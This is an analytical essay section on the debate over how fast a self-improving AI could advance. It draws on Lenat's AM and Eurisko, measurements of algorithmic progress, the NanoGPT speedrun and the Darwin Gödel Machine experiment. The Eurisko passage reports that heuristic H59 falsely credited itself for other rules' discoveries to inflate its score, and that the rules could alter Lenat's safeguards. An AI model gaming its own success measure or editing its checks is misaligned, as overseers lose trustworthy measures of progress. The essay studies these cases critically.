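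Hanson preferred what psychologists call the outside view, predicting a case from the results of similar past cases instead of from its details. For example, people can better predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping by asking when they finished last year than by planning each trip. Hanson warned that new theories are easy to invent and that people should first test them on familiar problems. Yudkowsky accepted that the outside view works for Christmas shopping, because one year is much like another, but people disagree about which past cases are similar to AI. Hanson chose economic transitions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the improvement of computer chips, and someone in an online discussion chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, all of which had been wrong.

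*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes a related objection, that Hanson never states what rule allows him to extrapolate a trend. Its example is a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York, which would change the economy within minutes. Past economic transitions took far longer, but nobody would use their speed to judge how dangerous the bomb was. People can tell that the trend is irrelevant only because they know how bombs work. By the same argument, they would need to know how self-improving AI works before deciding whether economic history applies to it.

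A commenter, evidently Hanson, wrote that critics "offer no other basis for estimating such rates" and appeal only to uncertainty. The post's author answered that designs for extremely capable AI exist and are probably simple, so the path to them need not be long. This is a reason to think fast progress is possible, but it provides no estimate of the rate, so Hanson's objection still applies.

But the lack of a better estimate doesn't make an extrapolation reliable. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* draws a weaker conclusion from the same history. Growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons economists don't fully understand, so it is sensible to assign some probability to it speeding up again. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the next doubling time would be two weeks or four years.

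Epoch's estimates of r now provide another basis for estimating rates. They are uncertain, but they come from software, which is much closer than farming to what a seed AI would work on. They also separate the difficulty of the problem from the effort put into solving it, which world output can't do because it combines ideas, population, land and machines in one number.

History is a much better guide to the steps that an AI's redesign of itself would leave unchanged than to what happens when the researchers themselves become more capable. If a new chip still needs a factory, or a new drug still needs months of trials, past experience gives a reasonable idea of how long that will take.

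## Eurisko, an early program that rewrote its own rules

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University in the early 1980s, edited the rules it worked by, whereas neither evolution nor the economy includes a mind that edits itself. Both sides of the debate over self-improving AI cited the program in 1998.

### How AM found numbers and then stalled

Eurisko grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat built for his 1976 doctoral dissertation. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and explored them without a particular problem to solve. It used heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes two of them. One was to look for examples of any new concept, and the other was to try a more general version of a concept that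 had few examples.

AM's most important step took it from sets to numbers. Haase, who partly rebuilt both of Lenat's programs at MIT, explains this step in *Discovery Systems* (1987). AM loosened its test for whether two lists are equal into a test for whether they have the same length. Another rule then searched for a way to make any two lists of the same length identical. The method it found was to replace every element with the symbol T, so a list of three Ts could stand for the number three. Lenat, not the program, recognised these lists as numbers and named them.

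AM went on to addition, multiplication, divisors and prime numbers. It proposed Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. But after about 200 discoveries, it began to define concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. According to Johnson, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

Lenat first blamed the rules, which he had written for sets and which suited arithmetic badly, but adding some new ones raised the success rate only slightly. *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the later program, gave a different explanation. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Its definition of a set of sets, for example, was about two lines long, and replacing "set" with "list" gave another sensible concept. Elementary mathematics is unusually compact in Lisp, so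 small changes often produced something meaningful. As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to them mostly produced nonsense.

Haase found another cause. The rule that produced numbers could detect only a few simple kinds of similarity between lists, and a row of identical Ts had no structure left for it to examine. AM therefore used its most productive rule only once. Its success in producing numbers had created something close to what Yudkowsky later called a bottleneck.

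### Rules that work on rules

To fix this, Lenat let the program improve its heuristics as well as its concepts. In Yudkowsky's summary, heuristics that apply to any domain can also apply to the domain of heuristics, and so improve themselves.

The idea failed when Lenat first tried it. Each rule had an IF part and a THEN part, many of them more than a page of code, so almost every change made the rule useless or worse. Over about six years, he divided the rules into dozens of small "slots", each with a known purpose. One slot might hold a quick test of whether the rule could be relevant, another a slower test of whether it was, and another the instructions for defining new concepts. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful rules. Eurisko could also add new kinds of slot, and on average it needed one for every seven rules it found.

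Lenat described how Eurisko generalised one of its rules, H12. Another heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often succeeded, as H12 had, so Eurisko added the job to its task list and later carried it out. H12's quick test joined several conditions with AND. A third heuristic replaced the AND with OR, so the new version passed the test if any one condition held, rather than only if all of them did.

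When Eurisko tried the new version, the heuristic passed the quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before, and the test ran no faster. Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited generalising the quick test at all. Most of these rules were probably too strict, so Eurisko applied each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

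This was recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because the surviving rules made later changes to other rules more likely to work. It was also slow. Lenat estimated that testing a rule took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because Eurisko might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge one rule.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. A ship had about fifty design features, such as armour, engines and weapons, and a fleet could have up to a hundred ships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, and turned the differences between winners and losers into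 new design rules. According to Johnson, it simulated about 10,000 battles in total.

Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents had about twenty ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko's fleet lost fifty ships while destroying nineteen of the opponent's twenty, then destroyed the last one. Some opponents resigned almost at once.

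The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough in the first year. But Eurisko had kept general lessons from the earlier runs, including a rule that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not at it. It designed a fleet of mostly fast ships with no armour and won again. The organisers said they would end the tournaments if it won a third time, so Lenat withdrew it.

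Luck is unlikely to explain these results. Lenat reported that the 1981 tournament had six knockout rounds, and a player with an even chance in each round would win all six once in 64 attempts. The second win is also some evidence that one gain can make the next easier, since what Eurisko learned in the first year saved time in the second.

Eurisko did this with Lenat's help. After about every twelve hours of computing, he read the results, removed rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won without the other. These percentages are his impression, since he reported no run without his help for comparison. He credited the program with all the innovative designs, but said that some of its mistakes would have wasted enormous amounts of time if he hadn't caught them.

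Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew cut its size to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real ships.

The wins nevertheless support Yudkowsky's claim that human designers miss a lot. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to search for the best fleet and settled on about twenty huge ships. Eurisko, running on a personal computer, found a far better design. But Lenat chose the game partly because people had hardly explored it and because Eurisko could test a fleet in 2 to 30 minutes, and easy large gains are most likely under those conditions.

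### Mathematics, its own code and false credit

Eurisko did much worse in elementary mathematics, a field that people had studied for a long time. In about 500 hours of computing, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, or one for every 45 hours. None was a powerful new rule about sets or numbers, and Lenat suspected that mathematicians had left little for such a simple method to find.

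Eurisko's work on its own code is more relevant to a seed AI. It had two commands for testing equality, a fast, narrow one and a slower, more general one. It worked out how they were related and tried the fast one in place of the slow one throughout its code. This brought occasional improvements, but most of the substitutions introduced errors. Lenat had also designed Eurisko to be able to rewrite its procedure for choosing and carrying out tasks, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". Eurisko therefore improved its rules and sometimes the format in which it stored them, but not the central procedure that used them.

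Some of Eurisko's apparent improvements were not real. Eurisko scored each heuristic's worth, up to a maximum of about 1,000. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited until he saw how it worked. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it received credit for work that other rules had done. Eurisko's rules could change any safeguard Lenat added, so he finally moved a small part of the code to where they could not change it.

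Another new heuristic was to delete all heuristics the machine had created, because they were terrible. It was among the first that Eurisko deleted, which ended the problem. The fault with H59 was instead in the measure of success. A self-improving system needs a way to tell which changes are better, and if it can alter that measure, a rising score no longer shows that it is improving.

### Why did the programs work?

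Two papers in the August 1984 issue of *Artificial Intelligence* debated what Lenat had achieved. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used Lenat's program as an example of a wider fault in AI research, building large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory they embodied. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its performance, partly because Lenat had described the program in informal outlines instead of publishing its code. According to *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a blog post that collects his papers, this led to misunderstandings in later criticism.

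Even AM's discovery of prime numbers has more than one explanation. Johnson attributes it to a heuristic for examining extreme cases, which led AM to numbers with only two divisors. Haase attributes it to a different heuristic, which detected that some factorisations of a number were pairs and made a new concept from the overlap.

The other paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, was Lenat's reply, written with the computer scientist John Seely Brown. They emphasised how the programs represented their concepts, and asked where the meaning of AM's discoveries came from. This was a substantial concession. If AM succeeded because Lisp happened to suit mathematics, then much of its apparent creativity came from the designers of Lisp and from Lenat, who interpreted the results.

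Lenat had by then offered three explanations for why AM got stuck: too few heuristics, an unsuitable representation, and too little knowledge of the world. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, objected that nobody had tested these explanations. He suggested that none of the three mattered much, because AM's basic operations could hardly avoid producing interesting mathematics. He had some evidence from a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, which applied a set of operations by brute force, without clever rules for choosing among them. It rediscovered many of AM's concepts, from addition to logarithms. Shen's operations differed from AM's, so the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a run of discoveries may be better evidence of a rich field than of a good search method.

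### From Eurisko to Cyc

Lenat came to believe that both programs had lacked knowledge. In a 1987 paper that Dietterich quotes, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum wrote that the ultimate limitation was "the need to have a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine", rather than computing time or the need for new representations. "Consensus reality" means the ordinary facts that everybody takes for granted. Lenat had started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply these facts, which people wrote out in a logical language. He originally intended Cyc to support a discovery program like Eurisko.

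Eleven years later, Lenat (1995) was still optimistic, thinking Cyc was close to supporting machine learning and the understanding of ordinary language, and expecting a great deal from both within ten years. In 2001 Hanson defended the project by quoting a report that Cyc had outscored all the other systems combined in a Pentagon test in July 1998, a result that came from Lenat's own company.

Cyc survived as a commercial product, with customers in finance, energy and health care, but it never became the self-educating system Lenat had planned. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that the leading technology companies had turned to neural networks and had either rejected or forgotten Lenat's approach. It quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI".

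### Two readings of one program

Like Lenat, Hanson concluded from Eurisko that few big wins remained. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from Lenat's career, arguing that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and failed when he tried to use many smaller ones.

Eurisko's development doesn't fit either reading well. Lenat had the big insight, applying heuristics to heuristics, by 1976, but it produced almost nothing until he had spent years dividing the rules into smaller parts. This counts against Yudkowsky, since the insight was easy to state but took a lot of detailed work to use. Lenat also did most of that work himself. Eurisko could extend the new format once it existed, but it needed a person to get it past the bottleneck.

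Hanson's reading relies on Lenat's judgement, which is weaker evidence than the program itself. Lenat changed his explanation twice without a decisive experiment, and his belief that few big wins remained now looks wrong, since researchers developed many of the methods behind today's neural networks after he came to that view. Cyc's failure doesn't show that Yudkowsky was right either, because Cyc tested only one way of accumulating knowledge, which was to enter it by hand in formal logic.

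Eurisko shows that a program can usefully revise its own rules and find a large gain that experts have missed, but a single system can't show how often this happens. The tournament results are the most reliable part of the record, because they depended on opponents and organisers as well as on Lenat. Nearly everything known about how Eurisko reached them comes from Lenat, who chose which examples to publish. His reports of failure deserve more trust than his reports of success, because he had good reason to announce a long run of self-improvement if he had seen one. Eurisko is therefore better evidence that such a run is hard to sustain than that it is easy to start, at least for a program with so little knowledge and computing power.

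Other researchers had little opportunity to check Lenat's work. According to a summary from the University of Edinburgh, very little later work built on AM, whose behaviour was difficult to replicate or extend. Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself and later said he had no copy. After he died in August 2023, his password-protected files in an archive of Stanford's old computer system became public. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding both programs there that year, along with files related to Traveller.

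Eurisko now runs again. A programmer known as seveno4 got it working with almost no changes on Medley, a modern revival of the Lisp system that Lenat used. Seveno4 published instructions for starting it, but no results. Nobody appears to have published an independent repeat of the Traveller experiment. The recovered files may also differ from the version that won, because Lenat did much of the work on Xerox machines whose saved contents are probably lost. If the necessary parts have survived, the most useful experiment would be to run Eurisko on the 1981 rules many times, with and without someone removing its bad ideas every morning, to replace Lenat's 60/40 estimate with a measurement.

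## How gains have arrived in AI research done by people

Machine learning since 2012 is a much larger sample than Eurisko, which was one program with one author. Thousands of researchers have tried to get more ability out of each unit of computing power, and several groups have measured their progress. The total gain is a factor of thousands, which could come from hundreds of small improvements or a few large ones.

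### Measuring better methods

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 90 units of computing power to reach a certain score and a new one needs 30, the gain is 3. For language models, the score is normally the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

The best-known estimate of efficiency gains comes from a 2024 comparison of hundreds of published language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports their result as a doubling of efficiency every eight months, or about 2.8-fold a year and 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Later estimates are higher. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold a year, with a very wide range, and the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,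 which Yudkowsky co-founded, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year for "catch-up" progress.

Catch-up progress is how quickly it gets cheaper to match an ability level that a model has already reached. Developers who are catching up know that the level is possible, and they can copy published methods and train on the leading model's answers. A system trying to go beyond every existing model has none of these advantages, so the catch-up rate probably overstates how fast it could improve.

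Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that imply costs halve every six to eight months. Two are for the cost of training a model, but the third is for the cost of running a finished one, which fell mostly because developers trained small models to imitate large ones.

Estimates of the rate of progress differ even for a single task. Cunningham and colleagues write that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold a year for the same kind of model. He counts arithmetic operations, which leaves out gains from keeping the chips busier, and he holds the training text fixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver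 of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

### Two changes and a long tail

A yearly rate doesn't show how many improvements produced it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out by experiment. They started with a small transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and varied one part at a time, such as the method for marking the positions of words or the rule for adjusting the weights. They measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

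Most of these changes gave less than a 1.5-fold gain, and a handful approached or exceeded twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains came to 21.7-fold, including the move from older networks called LSTMs to transformers. When the researchers combined all the changes in one model, they measured only a 7.9-fold gain. This is a problem for the argument that small gains are enough, because the combined effect of many small gains can be much less than their product.

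Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward, whereas a transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares each word directly with the earlier ones. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, while the parts researchers had added to transformers since 2017 gave about the same advantage at every size tested.

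Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to the computing power of a leading model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column below shows each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
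| All other changes in the study | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The second row is a 2022 correction by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to a rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. The rule was for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text, and it recommended too little text. The original and corrected rules give nearly the same efficiency at small scale, which is partly why the OpenAI researchers made the mistake.

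On these figures, Yudkowsky was closer to right than Hanson about step sizes, since one change of architecture contributed more than everything else combined. But the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the researchers extended the fitted trends to about a million times the computing power at which they begin. A small error in the slope would greatly change the figure of 352. The study also leaves out better training text and the newer methods that train models to reason at length.

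Its total is 6.5 times smaller than the one Ho and colleagues found, and many small improvements could account for some of the difference. If they account for all of it, the two large changes still supply 72% of the gain, down from 88%. That is still far from Hanson's picture, in which small improvements make up most of the total.

### The same idea on a small computer

If the value of an idea depends on scale, an improvement has no single size. The next table shows the estimated gain from methods between 2012 and 2023 for three amounts of computing power, measured in arithmetic operations per training run. The figures come from the study and from Gundlach's later article.

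| Computing power for training | Gain, 2012 to 2023 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | 20-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10¹⁸ operations | 155-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² operations | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |

At the smallest scale, better methods brought smaller gains than better chips, which improved about 32-fold in a decade. Across the table, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the gain from better methods by about 2.3.

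A laboratory can therefore appear to make steady algorithmic progress without having a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues imagine one that trains the same kind of transformer every year, each time with 4.1 times as much computing power as the year before, in line with the historical trend. Its methods seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

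This matters for a seed AI with little computing power, which is how Yudkowsky pictured the early stages in 1998. In his most hopeful example, the first design wasted 99% of its hardware, so a redesign could bring a hundredfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at small scale, everything the field discovered in about a decade adds up to a smaller gain, about 76-fold. Their experiments found a 7.9-fold gain, and the rest comes from published estimates for better text, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that use only part of themselves at a time.

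The system would also struggle to recognise its best ideas. A change that gives a 300-fold gain on a large computer may look like one of several modest improvements on a small one. Some methods may even make small models worse and large ones better, and a system that tested them only at small scale would discard them.

An AI with fixed hardware could still have the largest computers in existence if it worked inside a leading company, and new architectures already show much of their advantage at that scale. It would lose only the part of past progress that came from the yearly growth in computing power, though that part may be considerable. Cunningham and colleagues used a return to research of 1, which assumes that efficiency grows as fast as research inputs, about threefold a year. If efficiency at a fixed scale grows only 1.6-fold a year, the return is about 0.4. The true figure could be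 higher, since most of those inputs went into methods for large models.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a record of individual improvements. Participants compete to train a language model in the least time to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The contest began with a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2 in 45 minutes. Participants may change almost anything except the stream of text, and everyone can build on the code behind the current record. Because the chips and the text stay the same, a new record nearly always reflects a better method or better software.

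*Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's home page, lists the times and what each contestant changed. The last column below shows how much faster each training run was than the previous record.

| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change | Faster by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's program | – |
| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 | Tuned learning rate, new way of marking word positions | 43% |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new rule for adjusting the weights | 26% |
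| 4 | October 2024 | 22.3 | Refinements to Muon | 12% |
| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 | Four changes to the network and its starting weights | 47% |
| 6 | October 2024 | 13.1 | Muon's calculations divided among the chips | 16% |
| 7 | October 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of the PyTorch software library | 9% |
| 8 | November 2024 | 10.8 | Separate tables for input and output words | 11% |
| 9 | November 2024 | 8.2 | Shortcut connections and two other changes | 32% |
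| 10 | November 2024 | 7.8 | Less precise numbers | 5% |
| 11 | November 2024 | 7.2 | More shortcuts, doubled learning rate | 8% |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, new software for comparing words | 43% |
| 13 | November 2024 | 4.66 | Attention span that grows during training | 8% |
| 14 | December 2024 | 4.41 | Extra word tables inside the network | 6% |
| 15 | December 2024 | 3.95 | Rearranged tables, faster code | 12% |
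| 16 | December 2024 | 3.80 | Split tables, attention to nearby blocks of text | 4% |
| 17 | December 2024 | 3.57 | Fewer tables, one attention layer removed | 6% |
| 18 | January 2025 | 3.4 | Tighter limit on output scores | 5% |
| 19 | January 2025 | 3.142 | Less precise final layer and two other changes | 8% |
| 20 | January 2025 | 2.992 | Five small changes | 5% |
| 21 | January 2025 | 2.933 | Smaller batches of text | 2% |

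The organisers then tightened the rules, and record 21 took 3.014 minutes with newer software. Twenty further records cut the time to 2.345 minutes by October 2025. The individual improvements ranged from 0.2% to 3.8%, and a few of the runs probably missed the target loss narrowly. METR (2026) counts 77 records up to March 2026, when training took 1.43 minutes. Four are credited to an AI system alongside a person.

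| Records | Period | Total speed-up | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 21 | June 2024 to January 2025 | 15.3-fold | 15% |
| 22 to 41 | May to October 2025 | 1.29-fold | 1.3% |
| 42 to 77 | October 2025 to March 2026 | 1.64-fold | 1.4% |

The steps became much smaller. All but one of the first twenty were at least as large as the largest of the next twenty. But they didn't become rarer. Contestants set a record about every six days in the winter of 2024 and, after four months without one, about every eight days in the middle of 2025. The next 36 records came roughly every four days. Progress therefore sped up again in late 2025, although the average step had hardly changed. Clark had this pattern in mind when he asked about the rate of discovery. The list doesn't show how much of this came from better researchers or tools and how much from more people taking part.

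The five largest of the forty steps up to October 2025 account for 54% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The same five still account for a little under half of the gain to March 2026. The gains are skewed, but these five steps don't look much like big discoveries. Records 2, 5 and 9 each combined several changes. Record 12 came from adopting a software library that others had just released. Muon was the only new invention among the five, and its developers and another contributor needed two more records, 4 and 6, to get the rest of its value. The three Muon records together made training 1.6 times as fast, and the original idea supplied about half of that gain.

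METR, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, sorted all 77 records by how obvious the idea was and where it came from. The less original ideas, from trivial changes to adaptations that needed some expertise, produced a gain of about 21-fold. The deeper ideas produced only 1.5-fold, and the two multiply to give the 31-fold total. Techniques that contestants imported directly from papers or libraries contributed 6.7-fold, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and new inventions 1.6-fold. Sorting ideas by depth requires judgement, but the gap is wide enough that some misclassification would not close it.

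So the large early steps mostly show how far Karpathy's starting program lagged behind published research. Once the contestants had caught up, they had to invent more. Only one of the first twenty records relied on a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Excluding Muon, these inventions together made training only about 1.3 times as fast, an average gain of slightly more than 1% each. An AI that starts from an outdated design might likewise find a series of large, easy gains, which would end when it reached the state of the art.

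*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes that lowered the record after July 2025 and roughly estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds. The four largest account for half of the 28 seconds saved, so even among small improvements, some matter several times as much as others.

The list of records leaves out failed attempts, a serious omission when judging whether improvements are easy. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reports that its author and two classmates at Yale ran dozens of failed experiments before they found a change to the attention mechanism that let them shorten training by 30 steps. In May 2026 this cut the record from 81.8 seconds to 81.2, a gain of 0.7%.

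A second contest uses a larger version of GPT-2 with 350 million parameters. Its first record was 5.8 hours and its second was 29.3 minutes, because Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, scaled up improvements already found in the small contest. Someone who saw only the second contest would see a single twelvefold jump, followed by six steps that together sped up training by a further factor of 1.2. The jump combined the improvements from about twenty earlier records, some of which included several separate changes. Hanson could fairly count it as many small gains, and Yudkowsky could count it as one, since he treated a long rewrite as one increment.

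The transfer also shows that small experiments can find methods that work at a larger scale. The methods that had made the small model train about 15 times as fast made the medium one train 12 times as fast. Muon has also been used to train the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. But Jordan agrees that some of the contest's tricks are unlikely to work on much larger models. Nobody in the contest replaced the transformer, either. If a better architecture shows its advantage only with far more computing power, a three-minute training run is unlikely to reveal it.

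### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over how to interpret one large advance, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017. The program learned the board game Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It was also simpler, because it used a single network to choose moves and judge positions, while the earlier program used two and had learned from human games.

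Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side of the debate, because a simple, general method had within days surpassed the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and had made much of the earlier machinery unnecessary. Hanson replied that a simple method's success at one board game is weak evidence about general intelligence, which he expected to need a great many different tools.

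Hanson was right that a single case couldn't settle the matter. A trend of AI systems gaining abilities while their designs stay simple would be more informative. The language models that followed make up a good part of such a trend, and to that extent later events favoured Yudkowsky's reading.

But AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence for a long run of self-improvement than the three days suggest. During those days the program improved its weights, while its architecture and learning rule stayed as DeepMind had written them. In terms of the 1998 debate, it gained knowledge and skill within a fixed design. DeepMind's researchers had improved the design before the run began, by simplifying the network and training method.

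### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and people still disagree about how many ideas separate them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 in a 2023 interview as the result of many small improvements rather than a few big ones. His description sounds like Hanson's experience of AI research.

Others attribute the gains mainly to training one old idea, the transformer, with far more computing power. They think most of the hundred improvements were engineering that let OpenAI train across more chips, and didn't make the model more capable for a given amount of computing. The first system to reach a new level also tends to contain workarounds that later versions drop, so its makers may remember more changes than actually mattered.

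Outsiders can't settle this by removing the changes one at a time, as Gundlach and colleagues did with their small transformer, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, training text or methods. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. A transformer's advantage grows with scale, but only if engineers can make the larger computers work together, and that may well take a hundred small improvements. If so, the small improvements were necessary but did not produce most of the gain.

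### Computing power, ideas and text

Historical growth rates give a rough split of the credit between computing power and better methods. The computing power used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If methods improved 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they supplied about 42% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Their share is 34% at the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and 25% at 1.6-fold, the rate for a fixed and fairly small scale. Computing power contributed more in every case, and the higher shares for methods include gains that appeared only because computing power had grown.

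*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that gains from better algorithms were about 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. The algorithmic gains were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over time. Grace thought these figures were optimistic, because people pay more attention to problems on which progress is fast. Her smooth curves for older software fit Hanson's view better than progress in language models does, so the transformer may be unusually important even within computing.

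Some of the progress that researchers credit to better methods may come from better training text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues this for language models in general. It describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up models and data, after which changes to architecture became more important again. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested the idea by comparing improvements to the model with improvements to its training text. The models went from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a recent open model. The text went from about nine billion tokens (words or parts of words), taken from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to a far larger and more carefully filtered collection. Better text accounted for most of the progress, though Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant.

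Gundlach is more cautious about the gains from better training text. OpenAI appears to have trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, which wastes computing power, so part of the apparent gain from better text comes from having enough text to use each piece only once. He suspects that better quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, produced a two- to fourfold gain between 2019 and 2024.

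Improvements in training text are closer to Hanson's small pieces of knowledge than to a redesign of the model. But they can also build on each other. For the newer collections, researchers train a separate model to predict which pages will help, so a better model can select better text for its successor. An AI could take over this work more easily than it could invent a replacement for the transformer, because it can test a filter by training small models on the text the filter selects. It would still depend on what people had written, or on its own ability to write something more useful.

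## What AI systems find when they improve AI software

People found almost all of the machine learning improvements described so far, and they chose the starting point, the experiments and the measure of success. Since 2025, several groups have given part of this work to AI systems and published the results. These trials are the closest thing to a direct test of Hanson's question, though in most of them the AI worked on improving another program rather than itself.

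### Agents that rewrite scaffolds

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for realistic AI software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used tests instead in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They started with one coding agent, made of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

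In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the records of its past attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts some tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even when it scores worse than its parent. The model's weights and the rules for running the archive never change.

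The experiment ran for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. By the end, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in public software, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view a file by line numbers, to replace a single string instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and have another model pick the best. On SWE-bench, the best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent that people had built, but not the leading commercial ones.

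Part of the apparent gain was probably luck. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the score rose by 24 points, but on the full set it rose by only 16.5. A program that tries many versions and picks the highest scorer tends to pick one that got lucky on those tasks.

The rest of the gain carried over well to other models and benchmarks. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose less, from 23% to 33%. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the score on Polyglot, while the one evolved on Polyglot added only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

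Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the self-improvement was recursive. In a control experiment, the original agent, rather than the improved ones, wrote every new version. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This is some of the best evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a better system can find improvements that its predecessor could not. It shows that improvement continued for longer when improved agents wrote the new versions, but not that the gains accelerated.

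The best agent's ancestry also included two versions that scored worse than their parents. A program that accepted only immediate gains would have discarded them, so the highest-scoring agents don't always produce the best descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses agents by how well all their descendants perform.

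### Seven improvements in eight days

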